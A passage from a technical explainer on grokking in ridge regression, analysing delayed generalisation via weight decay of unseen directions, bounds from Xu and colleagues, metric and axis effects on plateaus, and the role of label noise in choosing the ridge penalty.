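The t2 bound is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay, while the t1 bound doesn't depend on λ. At large λ the t1 bound overestimates t1, because the proof ignores the shrinkage of the seen part due to weight decay. In the table for the two-weight model, that shrinkage halves the time to fit at λ = 1.

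**Learning rate.** Both bounds are proportional to 1/η, so changing the learning rate leaves their ratio the same.

Both t1 and t2 grow with the logarithm of the initial scale ν², but at different rates. Multiplying ν² by ten adds ln(10)/(2ηλ_min⁺(G)) steps to the t1 bound and a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ) to the t2 bound. So for small λ, a larger initialisation lengthens the delay.

Kim tested in a synthetic model whether the delay grows with the logarithm of the slow component's size. Rescaling that component of the weights, without changing any training prediction, shifted the delay by the logarithm of the scale factor, with no fitted parameters. In the two-weight model, starting at (3, 8) instead of (3, 4) leaves the training curve unchanged and lengthens the delay by 693 steps, or one half-life.

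More training examples slow the fitting because the loss is averaged over all n examples while the learning rate η stays fixed. If the feature vectors are nearly perpendicular and have length about 1, each example's error shrinks by a fraction of roughly η/n per step. The bound on t2 depends on n only through m − n, so it changes little until n is a sizeable fraction of m.

**Number of features.** Adding features adds unseen directions, which makes the unseen part longer, but the effect on the delay depends on how the features scale. If each feature has variance 1/m, the test error from the extra directions stays about the same, and so does t2.

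The exact dependence on n and m requires λ_min⁺(G), which depends on the sampled data. A quantitative bound on it exists for Gaussian features at finite n and m, although Xu and colleagues write that they know of none, only the Marchenko–Pastur law for the limit in which both go to infinity. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) includes the relevant result, Gordon's theorem. For a matrix of independent standard normal entries with N rows and k columns, where N is at least k, the smallest singular value is on average at least √N − √k, and it falls more than s below √N − √k with probability at most 2e^(−s²/2).

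Taking N = m and rescaling to variance 1/m gives a smallest non-zero eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ near (1 − √(n/m))², which matches the limit law. For n = 100 and m = 1,000 this is about 0.47, so λ_min⁺(G) is about 0.0047. The probability that λ_min⁺(G) is at least 0.0035 is 97.8% or higher.

### The experiments with Gaussian features

Xu and colleagues test the bounds in their ridge experiments with Gaussian features of variance 1/m. The features are the inputs themselves, and the true weight vector has length 1. The defaults are n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1, ν² = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, and both thresholds, ε and c, are 0.01. For this distribution the bounds simplify, provided ηλ is at most 0.01, to

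t1 ≤ n ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ηλ_min⁺(ΦᵀΦ))

t2 ≥ ln((m − n)ν²/(8mε)) / (2.02ηλ)

The paper plots these bounds as dashed lines without listing their values, but they can be calculated. With an eigenvalue of 0.47, t1 is at most about 1,500 steps, or about 2,000 with the more cautious eigenvalue. The lower bound on t2 is ln(11.25)/0.000202, or about 12,000 steps. The bounds therefore guarantee a delay of at least about 10,000 steps.

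The real delay should be about twice that. The training loss starts near 0.5. The 100 non-zero eigenvalues of G average about 0.01, so the loss falls by roughly 2% per step and reaches 0.01 after some 200 steps. Once the seen part has settled, the test error is about 0.9 × e^(−0.0002t) + 0.001, which reaches 0.01 near step 23,000. Both bounds are valid but loose. The t1 bound is loose by a factor of about seven, mostly because it treats every seen direction as if it shrank at the slowest rate.

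The experiments' default learning rate, η = 1, violates one of the main theorem's conditions, which requires η below 0.67 because b² is about 1.5 for these features. The separate results on t1 and t2 still apply, because they need only η < 1/(λ + λ_max(G)), which is about 57 here, and η < 1/λ. The condition on sample size also fails by a wide margin at n = 100, but it matters only for the final test error. That error is a weak test in this set-up, because predicting zero everywhere would already give a test error of 0.001, well under the threshold.

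In the plots, the measured times and the bounds change together as each setting varies. As λ shrinks, t2 grows in proportion to 1/λ. Fewer training examples make t1 earlier, extra features have little effect, and both times grow logarithmically with ν². The next table gives the two bounds, calculated from the formulas rather than measured, for several sample sizes with everything else at its default.

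| n | Eigenvalue (1 − √(n/m))² | Upper bound on t1 | Lower bound on t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 590 | 12,250 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 1,510 | 11,980 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 4,630 | 11,400 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 41,200 | 9,070 |

At n = 500 the bounds cross and no longer prove a delay, though one may still occur because the true t1 is far below 41,200. The smallest eigenvalue falls sharply as n approaches m, so some seen directions become almost as slow as the unseen ones. All the seen directions are much faster than the unseen ones only when m is several times n.

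### Random ReLU features

The same theory covers a two-layer network with a frozen random hidden layer. Xu and colleagues train the output weights of a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, to imitate a single ReLU neuron on 100-dimensional inputs. The defaults are 10,000 hidden units, 100 examples, η = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁵. A finite set of random units can't reproduce the target neuron exactly, so the target isn't strictly realisable, but 10,000 units can come close.

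As before, a smaller weight decay λ delays generalisation, and fewer examples speed up the fitting. Neither a wider network nor a larger initialisation noticeably lengthens the delay, though a larger initialisation here widens the gap between training and test loss while the model overfits.

That last result is compatible with the logarithmic growth in the linear experiments, where ν² has a different meaning. In the network, ν² sets the variance of the frozen hidden weights, and the trained output weights always start with variance 1. Doubling the hidden weights doubles every feature, which multiplies the early test error by four, but the unseen part still decays at rate ηλ. The extra wait should be only about two half-lives of the test error, which is easy to miss on a logarithmic step axis.

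Xu and colleagues again find grokking with random Fourier features, which are cosines of random projections of the input, but they report that it takes careful tuning. They also see the delay in linear regression with noisy labels, a case their theorems don't cover.

### Is there a plateau?

Once the seen part has gone, the test error in the two-weight model falls by 0.2% of its current value at every step, so it halves every 346 steps. On a linear step axis, the curve is steepest at the beginning and then flattens out. Plots of grokking usually look different, with test performance staying bad for a while and then suddenly improving.

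The same curve looks flat and then steep when the training steps are on a logarithmic axis. An error that decays as e^(−2ηλt) falls fastest on that axis at step 1/(2ηλ), which is step 500 in the two-weight model and step 5,000 in the Gaussian experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual reason for using this axis, which is that the delay can span orders of magnitude. A commenter on the LessWrong post *paper summary omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data* dislikes the convention because it "makes grokking look far more sudden than it actually is", and redrew the curves for five runs of modular addition on a linear axis.

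The choice of metric matters as well as the axis. Most grokking experiments report accuracy, which counts each prediction as right or wrong. Xu and colleagues define a regression equivalent, the share of new inputs on which the squared error is at most ε. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 features, 100 examples and λ = 10⁻⁵, this accuracy shows the familiar plateau, while the test loss in the same run declines smoothly.

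The two-weight model shows how this happens. If the test features are normally distributed, the prediction error on a new input is normal too, with variance equal to the test error. The share of inputs predicted to within 0.1 then follows directly:

| Steps | Test error | Share of new inputs predicted to within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.1 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.29 | 15% |
| 3,000 | 0.040 | 38% |
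| 4,000 | 0.0053 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 0.0007 | over 99.9% |

Between steps 100 and 1,000 the test error falls by more than 80%, but accuracy rises by only three percentage points. When the typical error is 15 times the tolerance, cutting it by more than half still leaves nearly every prediction wrong. Most of the gain in accuracy comes between steps 2,000 and 4,000, when the typical error falls below the tolerance. The plateau therefore appears on a linear axis too, even though the model improves at a steady rate throughout.

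Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) had already found, in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, that the sharp rise in a linear model's accuracy can be an artefact of how accuracy is measured rather than a change from "memorization" to "understanding". For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends calling grokking a phase transition only if some other quantity also changes sharply, preferably one tied to the mechanism. In ridge regression the obvious candidate is the length of the unseen part, but it shrinks by the same factor at every step from the start.

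In classification, the plateau in test error can be perfectly flat. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) derives an exact formula for the test error of a linear classifier with one fast and one slow direction. The slow weight shrinks steadily, but no test decision changes until it falls below a fixed fraction of the fast weight. The test error stays constant up to that point and then starts to fall.

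Test loss can also rise before it falls. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) distinguishes "grokking in accuracy", a late jump in test accuracy, from "grokking in loss", in which the test loss holds steady or climbs while the training loss drops, then falls later. Ridge regression can show this too, if the features are correlated. Suppose the two test features in the running example have a correlation of −0.9. At the starting weights (3, 4), their contributions largely cancel, and the test error is only 3.4. Training quickly removes the first weight, so the cancellation disappears. The test error climbs to about 14.5 by step 40, then declines at the slow rate of the second weight.

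## When shrinking the weights is enough to generalise

The two rates determine how long the test error takes to settle, but the level it settles at depends on the target. With the zero target, the error settles at zero because weight decay pulls every weight to its correct value. With any other target, part of the true weight vector θ* may lie in unseen directions, where weight decay pulls the model towards zero even if zero is wrong.

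### Where training ends

Training converges to the ridge solution θ_λ, which misses a fraction λ/(h + λ) of θ*'s component along each eigenvector of G with eigenvalue h. As λ goes to 0, this fraction goes to 0 in the seen directions (h > 0) but stays at 1 in the unseen ones (h = 0), so θ_λ tends to the projection of θ* onto the seen directions.

The seen part of θ* is also the minimum-norm interpolator. Every exact fit is the seen part of θ* plus some vector in the unseen directions. The two are perpendicular, so adding any nonzero vector of this kind increases the norm of the weights.

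Call the unseen part of the target θ*_⊥. When λ is small, the final weights differ from θ* by almost exactly this vector, so

final test error ≈ θ*_⊥ᵀ Σ θ*_⊥

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) uses the same expression for the error of the minimum-norm interpolator when the labels have no noise. In the title, "ridgeless" refers to the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero. Noisy labels add a second term to the error, which the next section covers.

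How small λ must be depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of G. The ridge solution falls short of the seen part of θ* by at most a fraction λ/(λ_min⁺(G) + λ) of that part's length. With the default settings of the Gaussian experiments, this bound is about 2%.

The labels equal Φθ*, and Φθ*_⊥ is zero, so they do not depend on θ*_⊥, the unseen part of the target. Weight decay removes the part of the random initialisation that lies in the unseen directions, but it cannot recover θ*_⊥.

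### A target that weight decay overshoots

Suppose the true weights of the two-weight model are (2, 3). The training example still has features (1, 0), so its label is 2 and doesn't depend on the true second weight. Training starts from (3, 4), with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 as before, and the first weight settles at 1.98. The second falls from 4 towards 0, passing its true value of 3.

| Steps | Second weight | Test error |
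|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 3.84 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.38 |
| 288 | 3.00 | 0.0004 |
| 693 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.54 | 6.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 8.84 |
| limit | 0 | 9.00 |

Near step 288 the second weight contributes almost no error, and the remaining error comes from the first weight's shortfall of 0.02. The test error then climbs to 9, the square of the true second weight. A model that always predicts zero has a test error of 2² + 3² = 13, so training ends up removing only the 4 that comes from the seen direction.

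The test error is below 0.01 only from step 256 to step 320. Measured by t2, the first step at which test error reaches a threshold, generalisation happens at step 256, although the error is above 0.01 again 65 steps later. This rise isn't visible in the training loss either, which drops below 0.01 at step 18 and is practically constant from about step 100. This is why Xu and colleagues' main theorem includes a separate guarantee that the test error ends up low and stays there.

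### Learning addition from one example

*The Geometry of Grokking* extends its two-weight model, which learned addition from 1 + 1 = 2, to three weights. It trains w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ on the single example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. From each of four starting points, the weights first reach the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3, where the model fits the example exactly. They then move straight to (1, 1, 1), the point of that plane closest to the origin. The path is straight because weight decay shrinks by the same factor every component of the weights that the example doesn't constrain.

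These are the weights of three-number addition, so the model gets every sum right. But suppose the true rule is "three times the first number", with weights (3, 0, 0). The example and its label are the same as before, so training follows the same path to (1, 1, 1). The unseen part of the target is now (2, −1, −1). If the test inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and unit variance, the final test error is 6, compared with 9 for always predicting zero.

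Addition works here because its weight vector, (1, 1, 1), is also the training feature vector, so the whole target lies in the seen direction. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 would have been less helpful. With that as the only example, the minimum-norm interpolator is (0.43, 0.86, 1.29), and its test error on addition is 0.43, compared with 3 for the zero function.

When the target lies within the seen directions, the only error is the shortfall caused by λ. In the notation used here, Kim bounds this error by λ_max(Σ)λ²‖(G + λI)⁻¹θ*‖². For the two-weight model with true weights (2, 0), the bound is 0.0004, which equals the actual error.

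If the features vary freely in all m dimensions, a target chosen without reference to the data almost never lies exactly within the seen directions. But the features may vary in only a few dimensions. Kim's synthetic model has 60 weights, but its features are built from 20 independent inputs, so only 20 directions in weight space affect predictions. Twenty examples would normally cover all of them, so weight decay would be enough for every target even though the model would have three times as many weights as examples.

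### Features of equal variance

Of the cases that are easy to calculate, the least favourable for weight decay is uncorrelated features of equal variance, as in Xu and colleagues' Gaussian experiments. No direction in weight space is special, so the n training examples span a random n-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional weight space.

Hastie and colleagues use this symmetry to find the average share of the target that falls inside the subspace. The matrix that projects onto an n-dimensional subspace has trace n. The trace is the sum, over the m coordinate directions, of the squared length that each one keeps after projection. By symmetry each keeps n/m on average, and so does any other fixed vector of length 1. On average, then,

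final test error = (1 − n/m) × test error of the zero function

With n = 100 and m = 1,000, the trained model loses 90% of the signal. To lose only 10%, it would need 900 examples. Hastie and colleagues prove that the model loses the same share with non-Gaussian features in the limit of large n and m, provided the features are independent, have the same variance and do not have very heavy tails.

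Extra features make this worse when the length of θ* is fixed, because the minimum-norm interpolator lies in the subspace that the examples span, and that subspace becomes a smaller part of parameter space as m grows. The interpolator's squared length is about n/m times that of θ*, so in the Gaussian experiments the final weights are less than a third as long as the true ones.

### Signal in a few strong features

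Weight decay does far better when some features vary much more than others and the target depends on the high-variance ones. A high-variance feature changes the training predictions a lot per unit of weight, so the exact fit with the smallest weight norm relies on it heavily.

Hastie and colleagues give a formula that makes this precise. Choose coordinates in which the features are uncorrelated, with variances s₁ to s_m. Then find the number κ for which

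a₁ + … + a_m = n, where aᵢ = κsᵢ/(1 + κsᵢ)

Each aᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is roughly the fraction of the true weight θ*ᵢ that the final model keeps. So n examples supply a total of n to share out, and features with higher variance get larger fractions. Rearranged into these terms, their formula for the final test error without noise is

n/(n − Σaⱼ²) × Σ sᵢ(1 − aᵢ)²(θ*ᵢ)²

With equal variances every aᵢ is n/m, and the formula reduces to the 1 − n/m rule.

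Suppose there are m = 1,000 features, ten with variance 100 and the rest with variance 1, and the target depends only on the ten high-variance features. The table gives the final test error as a fraction of the zero function's test error. The values come from the formula, an approximation that improves as n and m grow, so the first row is rough.

| n | All features of equal variance | Signal in the ten strong features |
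|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 45% |
| 20 | 98% | 21% |
| 50 | 95% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% |
| 200 | 80% | 0.2% |

At n = 100 the model keeps about 91% of each strong weight and 9% of each weak one. The strong features use about 9 of the 100 available degrees of freedom, and the 990 weak features share the rest. Unequal variances help only when the target depends on the strong features. If it depends on the weak ones, the model loses 99% of the signal, which is worse than with equal variances.

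The latent-space model of Hastie and colleagues is less artificial. A small number of hidden variables determine the target, and every feature is a noisy measurement of some mixture of them, so adding features adds measurements of the same few variables. They find that, for natural choices of the parameters, the test error keeps falling as m grows past n, and that the best λ tends to zero when there are many more features than examples.

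The effective rank is a standard summary of how unevenly variance is spread. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) defines it as the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ divided by the largest one. It is 1,000 for a thousand features of equal variance and 19.9 in the example with ten strong features.

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) characterise it using two refinements of effective rank in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. They prove that the minimum-norm interpolator can overfit benignly only if the directions that are unimportant for prediction greatly outnumber the examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to other norms and arrives at the same criteria for the Euclidean norm. Without noise, fitting the labels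 exactly does no harm, so generalisation depends only on whether the examples cover the directions that matter for prediction.

### Other ways of being short

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. For a sparse target, where most true weights are zero, penalising the sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm) is a much better choice. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, study noiseless regression with equal-variance Gaussian features, where m is much larger than n and the non-zero weights are all +1 or −1. They prove that an ℓ1 penalty below a critical strength recovers the target exactly if it has at most about n/(2 ln(m/n)) non-zero weights. For n = 100 and m = 1,000 that is roughly 20, although the result is exact only as m/n grows without limit. With the same n and m, ordinary weight decay loses 90% of the target.

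Kur and colleagues modify the ℓ1 norm slightly and vary the modification. On one side of a threshold the fitted model recovers the target, and on the other side it is no better than the zero function. The training error is close to zero on both sides. Small weights therefore help the model generalise only when they are small in a norm that suits the target.

Switching to the ℓ1 norm doesn't help in the three-weight example. Any non-negative weights that add up to 3 have an ℓ1 norm of 3, so the norm can't distinguish (3, 0, 0) from (1, 1, 1). Separating them would take more training examples.

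### The guarantee for general targets

Xu and colleagues nevertheless prove that the final test error is small for any realisable target, given enough examples. They do not mention unseen directions in their argument.

As shown earlier, the norm of the ridge solution is at most that of the true weight vector, ‖θ_λ‖ ≤ ‖θ*‖. Training therefore ends in the fixed set of models whose weights have norm at most ‖θ*‖, however large the starting weights were. If every model in that set has nearly the same error on the training examples as on new inputs, then so does the ridge solution.

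The tool for showing this is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit pure noise. Assign each training example a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, and find the model in the set whose predictions correlate best with the signs. The average of that best correlation is the complexity. For weights of length at most B, the best choice of θ points along the vector Σσᵢφ(xᵢ), and the correlation is B/n times the length of that vector. The signs are independent, so the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean squared length is the sum of the squared feature lengths, nL. This gives

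Rademacher complexity ≤ B√(L/n)

The number of weights m has dropped out. Only the length of θ and the length of the feature vectors count.

A standard theorem converts the complexity into a bound on test error. It needs two facts about the squared error of models in the set: it never exceeds 4b²‖θ*‖², where b bounds the length of any feature vector, and its slope with respect to the prediction is at most 4b‖θ*‖. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

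test error of θ_λ ≤ 2 × (its training loss) + Cb²‖θ*‖²/√n + 16b²‖θ*‖²√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)

where C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. The first term is at most λ‖θ*‖². To make the other two add up to at most ε, the proof asks for each to be at most ε/2, which for the last one means

n ≥ 2048 b⁴‖θ*‖⁴ ln(4/δ)/ε²

Xu and colleagues give ‖θ*‖ = 1, b² = 3/2 and ε = 0.01 for their Gaussian experiments. With δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 2 × 10⁸ examples, whereas the experiments use 100. The full theorem multiplies the required number by 16, because its proof applies this step with ε/4 in place of ε.

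Bounds of this type are usually very loose, so the gap alone is a poor guide to how well the model does in practice. Comparing the guarantee with the zero function's test error is more informative. That error is at most λ_max(Σ)‖θ*‖², which is at most b²‖θ*‖² divided by the effective rank. The guarantee can beat the zero function only if ε is below this last bound, so n must be at least 2048 ln(4/δ) times the square of the effective rank. With δ = 0.05, the effective rank must be below about √n/95.

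With equal-variance features the effective rank is m, so n would have to be about 9,000m² or more, which is impossible in an overparameterised model. The theorem still holds there, but its guarantee is no better than what predicting zero would achieve. It can guarantee more when a few strong features carry most of the variance, but even an effective rank of 20 would need at least 3.6 million examples.

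### What the Gaussian experiments test

In the experiments, the zero function already has a test error of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold for generalising.

The trained model's test error should end near 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, calculated from the 1 − n/m rule and the stated settings. The test error starts at about 1 because the random starting weights have a length of about 32, against a target of length 1. Removing the starting weights accounts for nearly all of the fall, from 1 to 0.001, and learning about the target accounts for the last 0.0001.

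In this set-up, even fitting the training data mostly means removing the starting weights. The labels have a mean square of about 0.001, so the zero function has a training loss of about 0.0005, again far below the threshold of 0.01.

A longer true weight vector would help only within a narrow range. With these values of n and m, the trained model passes the threshold and the zero function fails it only if the vector's length is between 3.16 and 3.33, which puts the zero function's error between 0.01 and 0.0111. If the vector is any longer, the trained model fails too.

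Xu and colleagues' simplified bounds for Gaussian features have the same restriction. They assume that ε is larger than ‖θ*‖²/m, which is the test error of the zero function.

The experiments are therefore good evidence about the delay, which hardly depends on the target when the starting weights are so much longer, but not evidence that weight decay helps a linear model learn a non-zero function. A better test would use features like those above, with ten strong ones and many weak ones. By the formula, the trained model's final error would then be about a hundredth of the zero function's, and the large starting weights on the weak features would still take a long time to decay.

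### Unseen directions that matter and unseen directions that don't

Some unseen directions are dead, so the model can't be wrong there. Counting them separately splits weight space into three sets of mutually perpendicular directions:

| Directions | Number in Kim's synthetic model | Effect of moving along them |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 8 | Changes predictions on training and new inputs |
| Unseen but active | 12 | Changes predictions on new inputs only |
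| Dead | 40 | Changes no predictions |

Kim calls the unseen directions that affect predictions the grokking subspace. With 8 training examples, 12 of the 20 directions that affect predictions remain unseen. Kim checked the last column by moving the trained weights a unit distance along each kind of direction, and the changes that should have been zero were zero up to rounding error.

Weight decay shrinks the 12 active and 40 dead directions at the same rate, so most of the decline in the weight norm has no effect on predictions. A model can have a large weight norm and still generalise well if that norm comes from dead directions. The target can also have a large component in those directions without harm, because Σ gives them no weight in the test error.

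The split also helps to explain the shape of the test-error curve near its end. Let u₀ be the unseen part of the starting weights and ρ = 1 − ηλ. (Kim's version includes momentum, which changes ρ.) Once the seen part has settled,

test error after t steps = final test error + 2ρᵗ(θ_λ − θ*)ᵀΣu₀ + ρ²ᵗu₀ᵀΣu₀

The last term is never negative, but the middle one can have either sign. Because ρ²ᵗ vanishes faster than ρᵗ, the middle term, unless it is zero, outweighs the last one late in training. If it is negative, the test error drops below its final value and then rises to it.

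This happened with the target (2, 3), where the formula gives 9 − 24ρᵗ + 16ρ²ᵗ, or (4ρᵗ − 3)², apart from the tiny error in the first weight. Starting the second weight at −4 instead of 4 changes the sign of the middle term. The test error then falls steadily from 50 to 9, so the model never generalises well.

Kim's compatibility condition is that Σ(θ_λ − θ*) has no component in the active unseen directions. The middle term is then zero for all starting weights, and the test error approaches its final value from above. If the condition fails, the starting weights determine whether the test error approaches from above or below.

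Kim treats this condition as an assumption about the data, to be checked case by case. For a noiseless realisable target, in the limit λ → 0, the condition holds exactly when the final test error is zero. In this limit θ_λ − θ* is −θ*_⊥, which is an unseen vector, and the test error is the inner product of θ*_⊥ with Σθ*_⊥. If Σθ*_⊥ has no unseen component, this inner product is zero. Conversely, if the test error is zero, then Σθ*_⊥ is zero and so has no unseen component.

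Whenever weight decay is not enough, some runs reach a lower error before the end than at the end. If the starting weights are drawn symmetrically around zero, the middle term is negative in half of the runs. The dip is often too small to notice. In the Gaussian experiments, the starting weights are almost perpendicular to the target, as random vectors in many dimensions are, and the same formula gives a typical dip of about 10⁻⁶ below a final error of 0.0009. The dip is large in the two-weight model because there is only one unseen direction, and a weight that starts beyond the target on the same side is almost certain to pass it.

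Kim ran the synthetic model with two targets, one within the seen directions and one generic. The gap between the test error and its final value shrank by 0.417% per step for the first and 0.208% for the second, matching the ρ²ᵗ and ρᵗ terms. A target the data don't fully cover therefore ends with a higher error and takes longer to reach it.

### Starting from zero

Hastie and colleagues give a short proof that gradient descent from θ = 0 converges to the minimum-norm interpolator without weight decay, if the learning rate is small enough. Weights that start at zero stay within the seen directions, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the only exact fit that lies entirely within them.

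Starting from zero saves thousands of steps in the two-weight model with target (2, 3). From (0, 0) with no weight decay, the first weight reaches 1.99 after 50 steps, the second stays at 0, and the test error is 9.00. From (3, 4) with weight decay, the test error is still 8.84 after 5,000 steps and is approaching the same 9. In the Gaussian experiments, a run from zero would begin at a test error of 0.001 and end at 0.0009, with no plateau or delay.

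In their discussion, Xu and colleagues describe grokking in ridge regression as a transition from a misspecified to a well-specified prior, where the prior is the assumption about the weights built into training. Without weight decay, the final model keeps its random starting values in the unseen directions, and these act as a guess about the target. When features have equal variance and nothing is known about the unseen part of the target, a random guess is worse on average than a guess of zero, because its squared length adds to the error. In the Gaussian experiments, it adds about 0.9 to an error of 0.0009.

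Kur and colleagues also attribute the delay to the slow decay of a part of the initialisation that is irrelevant to the training data. They examine the ridge solutions themselves, without any initialisation, and find that for noiseless labels the last reduction in training error brings no sharp gain in test error. The late improvement in ridge regression comes from weight decay removing the random initialisation, at a rate of ηλ per step, until the model reaches the point that a run from zero would have reached early.

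## Label noise and how strong the decay should be

With decay strength λ, the random starting weights last roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, and the final model keeps a share h/(h + λ) of the signal along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue h. Raising λ therefore removes the starting weights sooner but also shrinks the model further towards zero.

If the labels are exact, weight decay only adds error in the directions spanned by the training inputs. When the labels are noisy, it also has a benefit, because it shrinks whatever the model has fitted to the noise.

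### Bias and variance along one direction

Suppose each label is the true value plus an independent random error with mean zero and variance σ². Take a seen eigenvector with eigenvalue h, along which the true weight vector has component a. Plain least squares would estimate a with a random error of variance σ²/(nh). Ridge regression multiplies both the true component and this random error by h/(h + λ), so the expected squared error of the estimate is

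λ²a²/(h + λ)² + σ²h/(n(h + λ)²)

The first term is the squared bias from shrinking the signal, and the second is the variance from fitting the noise. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive the same two terms for predictions on the training inputs.

The two-weight model shows both roles of λ. In this example, the true weights are (2, 0), η is still 0.1, and the single label has noise of variance 0.4.

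| λ | Half-life of the unseen weight | Share of signal kept | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,931 steps | 99.9% | 0.000004 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 0.01 | 693 steps | 99% | 0.0004 | 0.392 | 0.393 |
| 0.1 | 69 steps | 91% | 0.033 | 0.331 | 0.364 |
| 1 | 6.6 steps | 50% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best λ for this direction:

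λ = σ²/(na²)

The eigenvalue h cancels, so the best decay strength depends only on the noise, the number of examples and the size of the true component. Here it is 0.4/4 = 0.1, the third row of the table.

### One λ for all directions

Each direction has its own best λ, but weight decay applies a single λ to all of them. This costs nothing if the target has no preferred direction. Then a² averages ‖θ*‖²/m along every eigenvector, and the same value is best everywhere:

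λ = σ²m/(n‖θ*‖²)

The unseen directions don't affect the choice of λ, because the final model misses all of a in those directions for any λ. The formula holds for any Σ and any set of training inputs, as long as the target is equally likely to point in any direction. It also holds for a fixed target if the features are Gaussian with equal variances. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) confirm that case in simulations in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*. Their penalty is n times the λ used here.

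For n = 100, m = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and ‖θ*‖ = 1, the best λ is 0.01 × 1,000/100 = 0.1. This is a thousand times the default in Xu and colleagues' Gaussian experiments, which have the same n, m and ‖θ*‖ but no noise. The next table estimates the effect of each λ in that set-up with this label noise added, using the standard random-matrix approximation. Test error here means the squared difference from the true function, so comparing with new noisy labels would add 0.01 to each test error.

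| λ | Steps until test error is below 0.01 | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23,600 | 0.00198 |
| 0.001 | 2,350 | 0.00178 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.00117 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.00099 |

Predicting zero everywhere gives a test error of 0.00100. With the default λ, the model's test error ends up twice that, after a delay of 23,600 steps. With the best λ, it ends up 1% lower than predicting zero, which is about the largest improvement 100 examples allow when the noise variance is ten times the signal variance. The delay also disappears, since at λ = 0.1 the training loss drops below 0.01 at about step 20.

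So in this case stronger decay is better on both counts, and someone who tuned λ for accuracy would never see grokking. The two roles conflict only when the labels are cleaner. At σ = 0.003 the formula gives a λ of about 0.0001, and training takes more than 20,000 steps to reach the best final model.

In practice nobody knows σ or θ*. Targets also have preferred directions, and then the best λ depends on which ones. Timmermans and Alvarez account for these directions with an equation for λ that, in the notation used here, replaces ‖θ*‖²/m with a weighted average of a² over the seen directions. The weight on each direction is h²/(h + λ)³, which is largest where h is twice λ. Since λ appears on both sides, they solve the equation by iteration, which they prove converges if the noise is small enough. They estimate the unknown quantities from preliminary ridge fits, using two in the overparameterised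 case. In their synthetic tests the resulting λ is close to the best possible.

### Labels that are nothing but noise

If the true function is zero and the labels are pure noise, the bias is zero and the variance falls as λ grows, so the best λ is unbounded. If the true function is zero and the labels have no noise, every positive λ eventually leads to the right answer.

A vanishing λ leads to the minimum-norm interpolator, which reproduces the noise exactly. For Gaussian features of equal variance, this adds an average of

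σ²n/(m − n − 1)

to the test error. With n = 100, m = 1,000 and σ = 0.1 that is 0.0011. With 900 examples it would be 0.09, nine times the noise variance, because some seen directions then have tiny eigenvalues and the fit needs large weights along them.

At n = 100, the learning curve would look just like grokking even though there was no signal to learn. With random initial weights of variance 1, the test error would fall from about 1 to 0.0011 long after the model had fitted its labels. When there is some signal, an exact fit has a lower test error than predicting zero only if the signal's variance is more than m/(m − n − 1) times the noise variance, or about 1.1 times here.

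### The delay with noisy labels, and the gap in the proof

Xu and colleagues ran ridge regression with noisy labels, using 100 examples with 50-dimensional inputs, 5,000 features, η = 1, λ = 10⁻⁵ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Generalisation was still delayed, and changing the noise level hardly affected the delay. This is expected from the update rule, because the part of the weights that the training data do not affect decays at the same rate whatever the labels are.

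These runs give little evidence about whether λ = 10⁻⁵ is a good choice. If the target had length 1 and no preferred direction, the best λ would be 0.5, which is 50,000 times larger.

The theorem assumes noiseless, realisable targets, but much of it still holds with noisy labels. The lower bound on t2 uses only the unseen part of the weights, so it is unchanged. The bound on t1 needs a small change because the proof compares the ridge solution with θ*, which no longer fits the training labels. If Φ has rank n, the minimum-norm interpolator does fit them and can replace θ* in the proof.

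The part that fails is the guarantee of a low final test error. It relies on the ridge solution being no longer than θ*, which follows from θ* having zero training loss. With noise, the training loss of θ* is about σ²/2, and the same comparison gives only

‖θ_λ‖² ≤ ‖θ*‖² + σ²/λ

For σ = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the bound on the squared length rises from 1 to 101. The number of examples the theorem requires grows with the square of this bound, so it increases by a factor of about 10,000. The bound becomes useless as λ goes to zero, but a small λ makes the delay long. Xu and colleagues write that an arbitrarily small λ "may impede generalization entirely" when no weight vector reproduces the target, and they leave this case open. The part of the target that the model can't express affects training much as noise does.

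Some of this is only a weakness of the proof, since the minimum-norm interpolator in the Gaussian set-up has a squared length of about 1.2, far below 101. But label noise also limits any proof that works by showing that training and test error are close. A model that fits noisy labels exactly has zero training error, while its error on new noisy labels is at least σ², so the gap between the two is at least σ². A proof for small λ would therefore need a different approach.

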